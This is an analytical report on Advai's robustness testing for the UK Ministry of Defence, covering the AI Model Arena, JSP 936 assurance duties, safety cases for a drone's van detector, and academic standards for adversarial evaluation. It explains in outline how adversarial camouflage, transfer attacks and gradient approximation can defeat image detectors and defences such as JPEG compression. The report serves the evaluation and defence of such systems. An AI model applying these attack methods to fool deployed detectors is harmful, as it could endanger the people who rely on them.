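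He has a good point about relevance. A detector's score on everyday photographs is a poor guide to how well it will find military vehicles from the air, and a test built for that job should be much better. But the Arena is still a benchmark in the ordinary sense of the word, because it gives many models the same tests and ranks them by score. The Defence AI Centre says in its announcement that the tool can automate evaluation against "Defence benchmarks", and DASA lists "Independent verification and benchmarking" among Advai's tools and achievements.

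Fawcett also claims that scenario-based evaluation avoids the problem of models trained for a known test, but this is true only if the scenarios change. They presumably have to stay the same within one competition, because he also says that every model faces identical tests. If Advai reuses them in the next competition, returning suppliers will know roughly what to expect, and the Arena will have this problem too. He does not say how often the tests change.

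### What the Arena leaves for later

The ministry wants to use the Arena's results to decide which models deserve a closer look. The best go on to the Defence Tech Scaler or other existing routes for new technology, and procurement teams then investigate them further. A supplier that does well in the Arena is not guaranteed a contract. The Defence AI Centre says that the Arena covers "initial key requirements", ahead of more comprehensive testing before deployment.

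The same announcement also says the Arena's approach will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. Both statements can be true if the intensive techniques are the manual reviews officials used to do at the same early stage. If they include the later tests, the second statement is much too optimistic.

Testing a detector on stored pictures does not show how well it will work on a drone. The detector may run quickly on Advai's computers but too slowly on the small processor that the drone can carry. The drone's camera may blur when it turns, the radio link may drop half of the frames, and an operator may learn to ignore the alarms. Somebody has to test for these problems on the finished drone, preferably with the soldiers who will use it.

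Swarms need further tests because the drones can fail together. They will probably carry the same detector, so a printed pattern that fools one may well fool them all. If ten drones each missed a van 20 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, all ten would miss it only about once in ten million attempts. Even a very accurate score for a single detector would not show how likely the drones are to fail together.

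Some problems appear only once people depend on a tool. Hogan Lovells' lawyers illustrate this with a fictional product called Raven Assist, which a defence organisation buys in a hurry to help analysts sort sensor data. The supplier's terms forbid its use in selecting targets. Later, a contractor connects it to another system, and its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer insists that a human made the decision, while the supplier thinks its terms have been broken. Testing Raven Assist's accuracy would not have settled the dispute. The lawyers think the Arena could help reduce such disputes, and they advise customers and suppliers to use it to look for integration risks and the likely limits of deployment as well as to compare scores.

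## What do Ministry of Defence rules require, and how much can a robustness test show?

The main rules for deciding whether a detector is fit for a British military drone are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They cover defence projects that include AI, apart from low-risk tools such as predictive text. The ministry's first example of what they cover is object detection for surveillance, so they apply to the van-spotting drone. Defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as AI built within the ministry, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

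In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as possible. In the cover note, however, the ministry calls the document an "ideal end state" in many respects and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Teams can also tailor the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. A missing test therefore does not automatically stop a project, although the ministry says that AI "must not be adopted" where it is too hard to assure.

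The current version of JSP 936 appears to be 1.1, from November 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army website, still cited it as the British position in July 2026. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so a new version may come soon. The Defence Secretary and other defence leaders also promised to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), and this could change the rules. Taskforce RAID, the sponsor of the drone-swarm competition, has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls", according to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. It is unclear whether any of these affect JSP 936.

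### Who accepts the remaining risk

Each main part of the ministry, such as the army or the navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the officer on the receiving side "must understand and accept the risk of using the product". If Dstl developed the drone and the army flew it, the army's officer would have to do this. The supplier and the tester provide evidence but can't accept the risk for the army.

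The project also needs approval, at a level that depends on its "AI ethical risk", a rating of how likely and how severe any harm would be. The army can itself approve projects rated minor or moderate. Major risks go to a ministry-wide body such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's top officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

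The rating counts only the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended, so a robustness test can affect who reviews the case. If a lenient fog test leads the project team to rate a major risk as moderate, the case may never reach the ministry-wide body that might have questioned the test.

The rating also depends on how the system is used. A detector that counts vans for a traffic survey could have the same test scores as one that helps to aim a weapon, but the ministry gives special attention to the second kind of use.

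### The van detector under JSP 936

JSP 936 relies on the idea of an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which a system is designed. The "approved" ODD is the part in which the system has performed acceptably, which is much the same as an operating boundary. The table shows the main duties for the van detector and how far a test of the model alone would meet them:

| Duty | Wording in JSP 936 | Does a model test answer it? |
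|---|---|---|
| Set and meet performance targets | "must be clearly defined for the operating context" | Yes, once the customer has set the targets |
| Test the whole range of conditions | "must include demonstration across the ODD including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases" | Mostly |
| Show that the testing was sufficient | "Evidence should be provided" | Mostly |
| Behave safely outside the range | "must be demonstrated" | Partly: the drone's response matters too |
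| Analyse attacks that use misleading inputs | "must include" them | Partly: an enemy's access matters too |
| Reduce the openings for attack | "should minimise insofar as is reasonably practicable the adversarial attack surface" | Partly: much depends on the drone's design |
| Deal with differences between the test set-up and the real system | "must be analysed, understood and mitigated" | No: needs trials on the drone |
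| Keep humans accountable and in control | "must be conducted", of an analysis of who does what | No: needs operators and rules of use |
| Monitor conditions in service | "must be monitored at a contextually appropriate rate" | Partly: the test supplies the limits |
| Check output behind risky decisions | "should have additional checks applied" | No: needs an expert |
| Retest after an update | "must include testing for both existing and new behaviours" | Yes, for the model itself |

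The Ministry of Defence sets no pass mark for the performance duty. It asks for a level of confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure" and leaves each project to decide what that means. Civilian rules have a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of 37 British and EU documents on assurance, found that the documents call for testing but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

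A small sample makes it easier for a detector that falls short of the requirement to pass. The detector in the earlier example found 92 of 100 vans, and the customer wanted at least 90 per cent. If the vans were all in separate scenes, a detector that finds only 88 per cent in the long run would find 92 or more about one time in seven. With 1,000 vans, it would almost never reach 92 per cent. JSP 936 contains no number that would stop a project team in a hurry from using the smaller test.

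The duty to test across the ODD has a similar weakness. The testing is a "must", but evidence that it was sufficient, such as a measure of how much of the ODD it covered, is only a "should". A tester could report results for fog, dusk and three flying heights without revealing how many combinations the test left out.

The ministry also recommends care with synthetic data, because a model may respond to features of an artificial image that a person wouldn't notice. The same caution applies to the simulated weather in most robustness tests. Such features may explain the odd drop in the detectors' confidence in the lightest simulated snow.

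For AI operating outside its ODD, JSP 936 uses "robust" in a slightly unusual way, to mean that the AI can handle inputs outside its intended design "and respond appropriately". A detector that finds no vans in thick fog but warns the operator that visibility is too poor might count as robust under this definition, although its recall would be zero. A test that measures only recall would not take the warning into account.

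A white-box test can find deliberate attacks that would fool the detector, but it can't show how likely an enemy is to succeed with them. The project must tell the risk owner about all remaining "known vulnerabilities". A team that tests less will know of fewer vulnerabilities, so the separate duty to analyse security threats is important.

### From the model to the whole drone

A detector can meet its target while the drone misses far too many vans. Suppose that the camera gets a usable picture of 95 per cent of the vans it flies over, the detector finds 92 per cent of those, and the operator notices 85 per cent of the resulting boxes. (These figures are invented.) Then

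0.95 × 0.92 × 0.85 ≈ 0.74

so the operator learns of only 74 per cent of the vans. But people can also make up for a model's mistakes. An operator who watches the video as well as the boxes may spot some of the vans that the detector missed. The Ministry of Defence allows for this, since it accepts that some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. Only a trial with real operators would show how much they help.

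Thales (2026), a large defence supplier, recommends that the ministry move from a "model-centric" approach to a "harness-centric" one. Thales uses "harness" to mean everything around the model, including its data, cyber security, human oversight and operating procedures. This approach would suit a company that builds whole systems, but it is also consistent with JSP 936. A project team that relies on tests from another set-up, such as the AI Model Arena, must work out how the drone differs from that set-up and deal with the differences.

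A model test is even less able to measure human responsibility. The ministry says the operator is not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour. Officials must identify who is responsible for each contribution. For the drone, that would include the people who checked the training labels, set the fog limit and wrote the rules for acting on a detection. A robustness result can help in writing those rules, for example by showing when an operator should not rely on the boxes.

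Once the drone is in service, somebody must monitor both its performance and the weather. Measuring performance is hard because nobody labels the vans in live video, so there are no right answers to compare with the detector's. An analyst could check a sample by eye, but if one frame in a hundred contains a van, the analyst would need to check about 10,000 frames to estimate recall from just 100 vans. JSP 936 requires monitoring at "an appropriate rate" and doesn't specify a sample.

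A van detector is still one of the easier systems to assure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) covers AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps, and lists testing assumptions that agents challenge, including repeatable behaviour, fixed connections to other systems and evidence that stays current. A detector largely meets these assumptions as long as nobody retrains it or changes the drone. In their June 2026 letter, the defence leaders said the ministry would explore tools with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". That aim is very ambitious if "any task" includes work by agents, or if the evaluation is meant to cover the system around the model.

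### Where a test result enters a safety case

JSP 936 requires projects to analyse the safety risks of AI and include them in the relevant safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into narrower claims, and supports each with evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) applies a similar method to American defence AI. It organises the evidence around explicit "assurance claims" and continues the process after the system enters service. The evidence ranges from records of where the training data came from to cyber security test reports.

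Suppose the drone also uses its detector to choose a landing spot from a height of 100 metres, and the main claim is that it will land on a vehicle no more than once in 10,000 landings. The argument could have three parts, again with invented figures:

- Flight records show that one chosen spot in 100 would have a van on it if the drone did not check.
- The robustness test shows that the detector misses 8 per cent of vans.
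- A laser rangefinder checks that the ground is flat, and trials show that it misses 10 per cent of vans.

If the detector and the rangefinder fail independently, the risk per landing is

0.01 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.00008

or once in 12,500 landings, which is within the limit.

The robustness result supports only the second part of the argument, and that support depends on several assumptions. The pictures the drone takes when landing have to resemble the test pictures. The customer's original requirement was for heights of 100 to 300 metres, so the test may cover the choice of a landing spot but not the descent. The drone also has to run the version of the model that the tester examined.

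The assumption that the two sensors fail independently is the most dangerous, because fog can affect both. In the earlier example, the detector missed 19 per cent of vans at a fog setting of 30. If the rangefinder missed half of them in the same fog, the drone would land on a van about once in 1,050 landings, nearly ten times the limit. The safety case therefore needs a rule against landing in thick fog. A robustness test can help set the fog limit for that rule, but only flight records can show whether crews follow it.

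The argument also depends on nobody trying to fool the detector. If every van had a roof pattern that hid it completely, the risk would be about once in 1,000 landings. A printed pattern shouldn't affect the rangefinder much, so a better rangefinder would reduce this risk even if the detector remained easy to fool. A test of the detector alone wouldn't measure that improvement.

Safety cases also have problems. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with people who would have to use them. It proved difficult to agree on objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict on the same case. Auditors also need to understand safety and data science. Suppliers may want to hide the part of the case that covers their own product, and the paper describes this conflict between trade secrets and safety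 as fundamental. If the supplier of the van detector kept its training data secret, the army would have to rely more on outside tests.

### What buyers and testers told the Turing Institute

The best recent evidence on that outside testing comes from *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), published by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The study draws on government guidance, public information on the market, and 15 interviews with government representatives and companies between August and October 2025. It covers national security, defence and policing, so the number of interviews about defence alone must have been small. Some interviewees worked for companies that could profit from a bigger market.

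The interviewees thought that the intelligence agencies had developed good assurance skills, while defence had "pockets of excellence" in testing generally but was "not mature" in AI assurance. Several called outside help "critical" for defence, which lacks the skills and resources to do all the work itself. Buyers also wanted independent tests because they were wary of suppliers assessing their own products. One interviewee, however, said that people in defence saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than getting things delivered.

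Secrecy is a serious obstacle to testing, because assurance companies often cannot see the training data or learn how the forces will use a model. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified pictures must be classified at least as highly as the pictures, so even a black-box test may need cleared staff and secure computers. Advai offers cleared staff, which gives it an advantage over many newcomers. Police forces told Karner and colleagues that secrecy pushed them towards the same few vetted companies, and this could also happen in defence.

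The study also found that nobody certifies assurance companies, so buyers struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. The companies struggle too, because high-level guidance doesn't specify which criteria to test against. Interviewees said that JSP 936 was useful for "anchoring and orientating" discussions but needed more detail. The missing pass marks in the van example are consistent with that view.

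Karner and colleagues recommend that government publish its assurance requirements, turn broad policy into detailed benchmarks, and give suppliers simple worksheets that list the evidence they need. They also want certification or a register for assurance companies, longer contracts, and trials of outside testers on low-risk uses. They propose running wargames with and without AI assurance to compare the results, and paying for independent research on what assurance companies offer, including feedback from their customers. These last two proposals are less obvious but would produce especially useful evidence. The study shows that people want assurance, but it did not measure whether assured systems failed less often.

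The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, will lead a new centre for AI measurement, according to Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon says the Defence AI Centre's new *AI Practitioner's Handbook* gives suppliers an important indication of how the ministry expects them to design and assure AI in practice.

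### How independent is Advai?

Each of Advai's roles is reasonable on its own, but combining some of them could create conflicts of interest. In the AI Model Arena, Advai designs tests with the buyer and gives suppliers feedback. It also sells assurance services and is included in the framework award for advising the Defence AI Centre.

The design of the tests matters because a company will tend to measure what its own tools measure well. If Advai is better at digital attacks than at field trials, it may advise a buyer in good faith that digital attacks are the important part. After receiving feedback, a supplier with a poor score may want more help than the Arena gives everyone, and Advai sells that kind of help. If Advai took the job, it would later be testing a model it had been paid to improve. As a small company, Advai also has a reason to please the ministry, which is under pressure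 to get AI into service quickly.

If Advai's tests in the Arena used secret camouflage patterns from its earlier attack research for Dstl, the company's feedback might help suppliers work out what the patterns looked like. If the tests left them out, the security scores would be based on weaker attacks than Advai knows how to make. There is no public information on whether the tests use them.

The published safeguards only partly address conflicts of interest. The Arena's automatic scoring makes it harder to favour one entry, but does not address the choice of tests or paid advice given beforehand. JSP 936 requires separate training, test and verification data, and describes verification data as data that a separate team uses to check the model independently. This protects against developers testing their own work, but JSP 936 has no rule on a tester's other customers. Advai may have its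 own policy on conflicts, and its contracts with the ministry may contain stricter terms.

There is still a good case for using a specialist company. Few people can design a strong attack on a detector, and a firm that tests models from many suppliers will see failures that a single project team would miss. There are also precedents. According to Karner and colleagues, the British company QinetiQ runs testing and evaluation at 16 of the ministry's sites. They also describe how police had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition. The laboratory subcontracted a private company, which put a public body with no product to sell between the buyer and the private tester.

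The ministry still needs its own expertise when it uses an outside tester. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, published by the technology trade association techUK, warns that a buyer who cannot characterise an AI system's failures has to "rely on the vendor". If Advai did the testing, such a buyer would have to rely on Advai instead. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends both a bigger assurance market and a ministry that is an "intelligent customer" of AI. The bigger market probably won't work well unless the ministry is such a customer.

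One official told Karner and colleagues of an ambition to divide the work differently. Government would set the criteria and thresholds, outside companies would test against them, and government would then validate the system with its own staff or another outside tester. In the Arena, officials could choose the pass marks, and a second company could retest a few of the leading models on pictures Advai has never seen. The second company could also do all the testing for any supplier that had paid Advai for advice.

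## Do Advai's methods meet the standards of academic adversarial machine learning?

Advai's methods resemble those in academic papers, but its public documents meet few of the standards that researchers set for each other, though it may follow good practice in private. It has published too little about how it got its results for another company to retest them. It has also recommended a defence without mentioning that researchers had shown how to get round it six years earlier.

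### What researchers expect

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues gave a checklist for people who claim that a model or defence resists attack. They wrote it because other researchers had quickly broken most published defences.

The checklist starts with the threat model. The claim "Our detector resists attack" is unscientific because it doesn't specify which result would disprove it. A testable version is that the detector still finds 90 per cent of vans when an attacker who knows everything about it changes each pixel by up to 3 per cent of its range. Carlini and colleagues also tell testers to assume that the attacker knows how any defence works, and consider a test without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

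Showing that a detector can be fooled takes much less evidence than showing that it can't. A single altered picture that others can check is enough to prove a weakness. To prove that there is none, the tester would have to rule out every change within the limit, and there are far too many to try. A detector that survives ten attacks may still be fooled by an eleventh.

Testers can underestimate even the attacks they have tried if they report only the strongest one. Suppose one attack hides 30 of 100 vans from a detector and another hides 40, with ten vans hidden by both. The detector still finds 60 vans under the stronger attack, but only 40 if an attacker can choose the better attack for each van. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting the detector's worst result on each picture across all the attacks tried.

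A failed attack is useful evidence if the attacker tried hard. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, while a determined search might find one quickly. They advise testers to keep adding steps to an attack until doubling the number no longer makes it more successful, and to include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.

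They also want researchers to release their code and trained models. When some of them retested a group of defences the year before, they spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than attacking them.

### How seven out of nine defences failed

That earlier work, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined nine defences accepted by ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their designers claimed that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that the designers had set.

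Rounding is a simple way to make a gradient useless. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the model. A pixel at 0.62 becomes 0.6, and it still becomes 0.6 if the attacker raises it to 0.621. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so it is zero and PGD can't use it to find an attack. But the weakness remains, because an attacker who raises the pixel past 0.65 changes the model's input to 0.7.

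To get past such a defence, Athalye and colleagues ran it normally to get the model's answer, then ignored it when calculating the gradient. If g is the defence and f is the model, they used the approximation

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

This works because a defence that cleans up a picture has to leave it looking much the same, so g(x) is close to x. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it still leads to a picture that fools the model.

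One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80 per cent accuracy under white-box attack, but pictures designed to fool a different model reduced its accuracy to 67 per cent. That should have worried its designers, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without. Athalye and colleagues then reduced its accuracy to 30 per cent.

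The gradient may also be misleading if a single-step attack beats one with many steps, if random changes cause failures that gradient-based attacks miss, or if an attacker who can change the picture without limit still fails on some pictures. A tester can run these checks with little effort and without inventing a new attack.

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training. The better one kept 47 per cent accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to about 3 per cent.

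In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences from leading conferences. By then most designers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defence.

These defences are mostly of historical interest now, but tests of newer vision models have a similar problem. Yahn (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacked twelve detectors built on transformers, using a method that learns which parts of a picture are most vulnerable and concentrates its changes there. In the best case, the method beat existing attacks by 83 per cent, which suggests that some earlier tests made detectors look more robust than they were.

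Limiting the size of a change can also exclude whole kinds of attack. GenAI Hub's *Hub researchers use concept-based attack to stress test AI safety* describes how British researchers used generative AI to create new pictures of a subject, such as a particular dog, in different poses and settings. The pictures look like ordinary photographs to people, but the model misclassifies them. The Hub claims that attacks that alter a single picture increasingly fail against robust systems. To use the new attack on a drone, though, an opponent would need some way to feed it an invented picture, so a tester would have to decide whether to include such attacks in the threat model.

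Many academics do not meet these standards either. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers from leading software engineering journals and conferences for ten common hazards that can invalidate a result. Every paper dealt inadequately with at least three. Advai should therefore not be compared with an ideal that most researchers only partly achieve.

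### What a certificate guarantees

Some researchers try to prove that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer, a guarantee called certified robustness. The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common answer. A small deliberate change has little effect on how often each answer comes up because the noise is much bigger.

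Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The classifier gives its most common answer on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and any other answer on at most a share p_B. No attacker can change the result of the vote with a change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99 per cent of values in a normal distribution lie below the point about 2.33 standard deviations above the average. R, the certified radius, is measured in L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

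With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 0.58. The next table applies this to a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1:

| Change to the picture | L2 distance | Within the radius? |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.005 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Every pixel by 0.01 | 1.0 | No |
| A patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each by 0.5 | 10 | No |
| Thin fog that brightens every pixel by 0.1 | 10 | No |

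The model might still work despite the patch or the fog, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. To get a radius of 10 with the same shares, σ would have to be about 4.3, and noise that strong would hide the van completely. Researchers have used different methods to develop certificates for patches of a limited size.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a model that has labelled a van as a tree will keep doing so. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a proof covers only the pictures tested. A drone would need a new calculation for each picture it takes, and a reliable calculation requires many noisy copies of the picture. If all of 100 copies give the same answer, the tester can be 99.9 per cent confident only that p_A is at least 93 per cent, which cuts the radius to about 0.375. At ten pictures a second, even 100 copies of each would mean running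 the model 1,000 times a second.

Advai does not seem to have published any robustness certificates. A certificate based on small pixel changes would have been of little use for its work on printed patterns anyway.

### Advai's tests against the checklist

Three pieces of Advai's work have enough public detail to compare with these standards. Carruthers describes the test of five detectors for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Bergna's *Adversarial Attacks for Facial Verification Systems* describes an attack on a face verification system, and his page *3D Adversarial Camouflage* describes the vehicle camouflage.

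| Standard | Detectors (NCSC) | Face verification | Vehicle camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Not disclosed | Pass as a particular person | Hide a vehicle |
| Attacker's knowledge | Gradients, by implication | No access to the model's internals | Not disclosed |
| Limit on the change | 1 per cent of each pixel's range | "Subtle"; size not disclosed | Must look like military camouflage; measure not disclosed |
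| Attack adapted to the defence | No sign of one | Meant to avoid checks for a live person; outcome not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Checks for misleading gradients | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Number of steps or attempts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Success rate | Charts of mAP only | Not disclosed | Not on the project page; 95 per cent in Bergna's CV, with no definition |
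| Code and settings | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Advai may have included the items marked "Not disclosed" in its tests, and its customers may have received full reports. But an outsider could not repeat any of the three tests, and Advai's other documents do not supply the missing details. In its case study on operational boundaries on the government's website, Advai writes that it uses "state-of-the-art techniques" to design its attacks, but it does not name them.

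The NCSC test comes closest to the standards, because it used open-source detectors and public pictures. But Carruthers names only three of the five detectors, and does not say which versions Advai used or how many pictures it altered. He warns that the results could differ in other situations and that users should test a model for their own purpose.

YOLOv5 scored worst and DETR best, but the results are stronger evidence that YOLOv5 is vulnerable than that DETR is robust. Carlini and colleagues think that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, so YOLOv5's poor score is a good reason to worry about it. DETR's better score may mean only that the attack did not suit it. DETR is a transformer-based detector, a type that Yahn later attacked with a specialised method. Testing with a second kind of attack would have helped to establish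 whether DETR is robust.

### The JPEG defence

Carruthers calls JPEG compression "particularly promising" as a defence because an attacker cannot easily include it in the gradient calculation. But Athalye and colleagues had already bypassed JPEG compression, among other defences, in 2018 by ignoring the compression when they calculated the gradient. Carruthers warns only about attackers who don't use gradients, but the 2018 result shows that the defence can also fail against attackers who do.

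Advai mainly used JPEG compression to spot tampering, by comparing the detector's results before and after compression. Athalye and colleagues attacked classifiers and did not test this comparison, but an adaptive attacker could look for a change that hides the van in both versions of the picture, so that the two results match. Carruthers does not mention trying such an attack. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, so the risk was already well known.

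Carruthers also does not say how many ordinary pictures Advai's filter would have removed by mistake. Carlini and colleagues recommend that anyone whose defence rejects pictures publish a curve showing how changing the rejection threshold affects ordinary pictures. Without this curve, a customer cannot tell whether the filter would throw away one ordinary picture in a thousand or one in five.

The strength of the compression matters too, and Carruthers does not give it. *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense*, a public demonstration from HEART, a free software library for testing models, applies the defence to the same attacked drone picture at two quality settings. At 75 out of 100, the picture hardly changes and many of the detector's boxes are still wrong. At 15, the detector recovers much of its performance, but the colours change strongly. Advai's customers would need to know which setting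 the company used and how well the detectors did on clean pictures at that setting.

Like Advai, HEART makes JPEG compression look like a better defence than it is. In its *DoD Tutorial*, written for testers at the US Department of Defense, a fictional engineer called Amelia uses JPEG to protect a drone's detector, and the detector's score under attack rises from 8.5 to 27.4 mAP. But she designs the attack for the unprotected detector, because the software cannot calculate gradients through the compression. The attack also takes a single step of 0.01, only a third of the 0.03 allowed.

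Amelia then tries a patch, which should survive JPEG compression better. In the published code, the boxes drawn on the patched picture seem to come from an earlier run on the clean picture, so they can't show what the patch did. These are serious faults in a tutorial on testing, but any reader can find them because the code is public. Nobody outside Advai can tell whether its NCSC test contains a similar mistake.

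### Papers by Advai's staff

Advai's staff do not appear to have published any academic papers on adversarial attacks as part of their work for the company. This is hard to confirm because a paper could list only a university or a customer as the affiliation, and Dstl may hold reports that it has not released. Damian Ruck, Advai's chief researcher, has a doctorate in computational social science and had published research before his 2021 talk at City, University of London, according to the university.

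Because there are no papers to consult, Bergna's project pages are the best guide to the methods. To test face verification, the team used open-source models to design altered photographs, then submitted them to commercial systems through the ordinary public interface. This is a transfer attack, a well-established black-box method. It was more realistic than many academic experiments in one respect, because it targeted products that people were using. The goal was also demanding, since the system had to accept the altered photograph as one particular person.

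Bergna says that the strongest attacks succeeded, but not how often. He also does not mention a control. Face verification systems sometimes confuse two people in unaltered photographs, so the team would need to show that the system rejected the originals. The team may have done this, but a non-disclosure agreement covers the details. In another case study on the government's website, Advai summarises a face verification test, probably the same one, and adds that the work covered fake imagery and "feature space" attacks, which target the list of numbers that a model uses to represent a face.

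The camouflage claim is harder to assess because a "highest recorded" result implies a comparison with other teams, which is fair only if they all used the same detector, similar vehicles and the same distances. The team covered more camera resolutions and heights than usual, which probably made the test better but also makes the result harder to compare with others. A public version on a standard detector would let other researchers check the claim.

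Advai (2024) describes much of the company's research as "experimental in nature, and therefore cutting edge". Experiments can also repeat old work, and readers cannot tell whether Advai's do without seeing the methods. The number of weaknesses found would not show whether the research is new either. Ghamizi and colleagues explain that any input that fools a model usually has many near-identical neighbours that also fool it. A tester could therefore report thousands of failures that all come from the same fault.

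### When secrecy is reasonable

Advai and its defence customers have good reason to keep some things secret. A published camouflage pattern would show an enemy what to add to its training images, and a published weakness in a detector that soldiers rely on could get them killed. Carlini and colleagues reject secrecy about how a defence works, but accept it for a small amount of information that the owner can easily replace and an attacker cannot extract.

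A set of test pictures can meet both conditions, because the tester can collect new ones and never has to show them to suppliers. Advai says on its website that only clients have access to its library of attacks. This rule is reasonable for a similar reason, since suppliers who knew the attacks in advance could train their models to resist only those. But a supplier can become a client, so Advai would need to keep some attacks back or change them regularly.

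Camouflage meets neither condition well. An enemy drone can photograph the truck as soon as it leaves the barracks, and repainting a fleet takes a long time. Secrecy may still protect the pattern until its first use, which could matter a great deal at the start of a war. After that, the army should assume the enemy has it.

A test that would not satisfy a journal is sometimes good enough for a buyer who only needs to know which of several detectors is best, but a weak attack can rank models in the wrong order. Under one such attack, thermometer encoding with adversarial training appeared to keep 80 per cent accuracy, against 47 per cent for adversarial training alone. A stronger attack reduced the first figure to 30 per cent and left the second at 47, so a buyer who relied on the weaker test would have chosen the worse model.

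There is a better argument that defence buyers can do without some of the academic standards. Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, consider white-box attacks mostly impractical against commercial systems, because other security measures usually protect the models. They say it is often more practical to strengthen those measures than the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that other design choices may deal with the risk without the accuracy loss that usually comes with a more robust model.

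In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised one classifier's accuracy under attack from 2 to 52 per cent but cut its ordinary accuracy from 93 to 83 per cent. An army that can add a second sensor might reasonably prefer the model with higher ordinary accuracy. The argument is weaker for drones than for software on a company's own servers, since an enemy can recover a crashed drone and extract the model. In either case, the buyer needs to know how much access to the model the tester assumed an attacker would have, and Advai could publish that without revealing any weaknesses.

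The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has published much more of its work in this field than Dstl has. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, funded defences and ways to test them. GARD researchers released a testbed called Armory, contributed to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and published APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. HEART is built on the IBM toolbox. America's opponents also have access to all of this, and DARPA evidently thought the benefit to its own side outweighed the risk.

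A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is closer to Advai's work for Dstl. According to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million to develop ways of attacking autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. The techniques include physical attacks on AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. DARPA officials say there is currently no way to assess such systems for these weaknesses once they are deployed.

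Like DARPA, Dstl disclosed the supplier, price and general subject of its contracts, in this case with Advai. But DARPA also explained what SABER was for and which kinds of system it would cover, while Dstl blacked out the specification of every deliverable. BAE Systems will presumably keep the weaknesses it finds in particular vehicles secret, and Advai should do the same for British vehicles.

The American example suggests that Dstl could publish general methods and tests on public models while keeping the results for military systems secret. The comparison is imperfect because GARD was a large research programme with universities that expected to publish, while Advai is a small company that sells its methods. But military secrecy does not explain the gaps in the NCSC test, which involved no military system. Advai could publish the attack, number of steps, JPEG setting and false-alarm rate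 for that test so that other researchers could try to break the defence.

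## Has Advai's defence work contributed to AI safety research?

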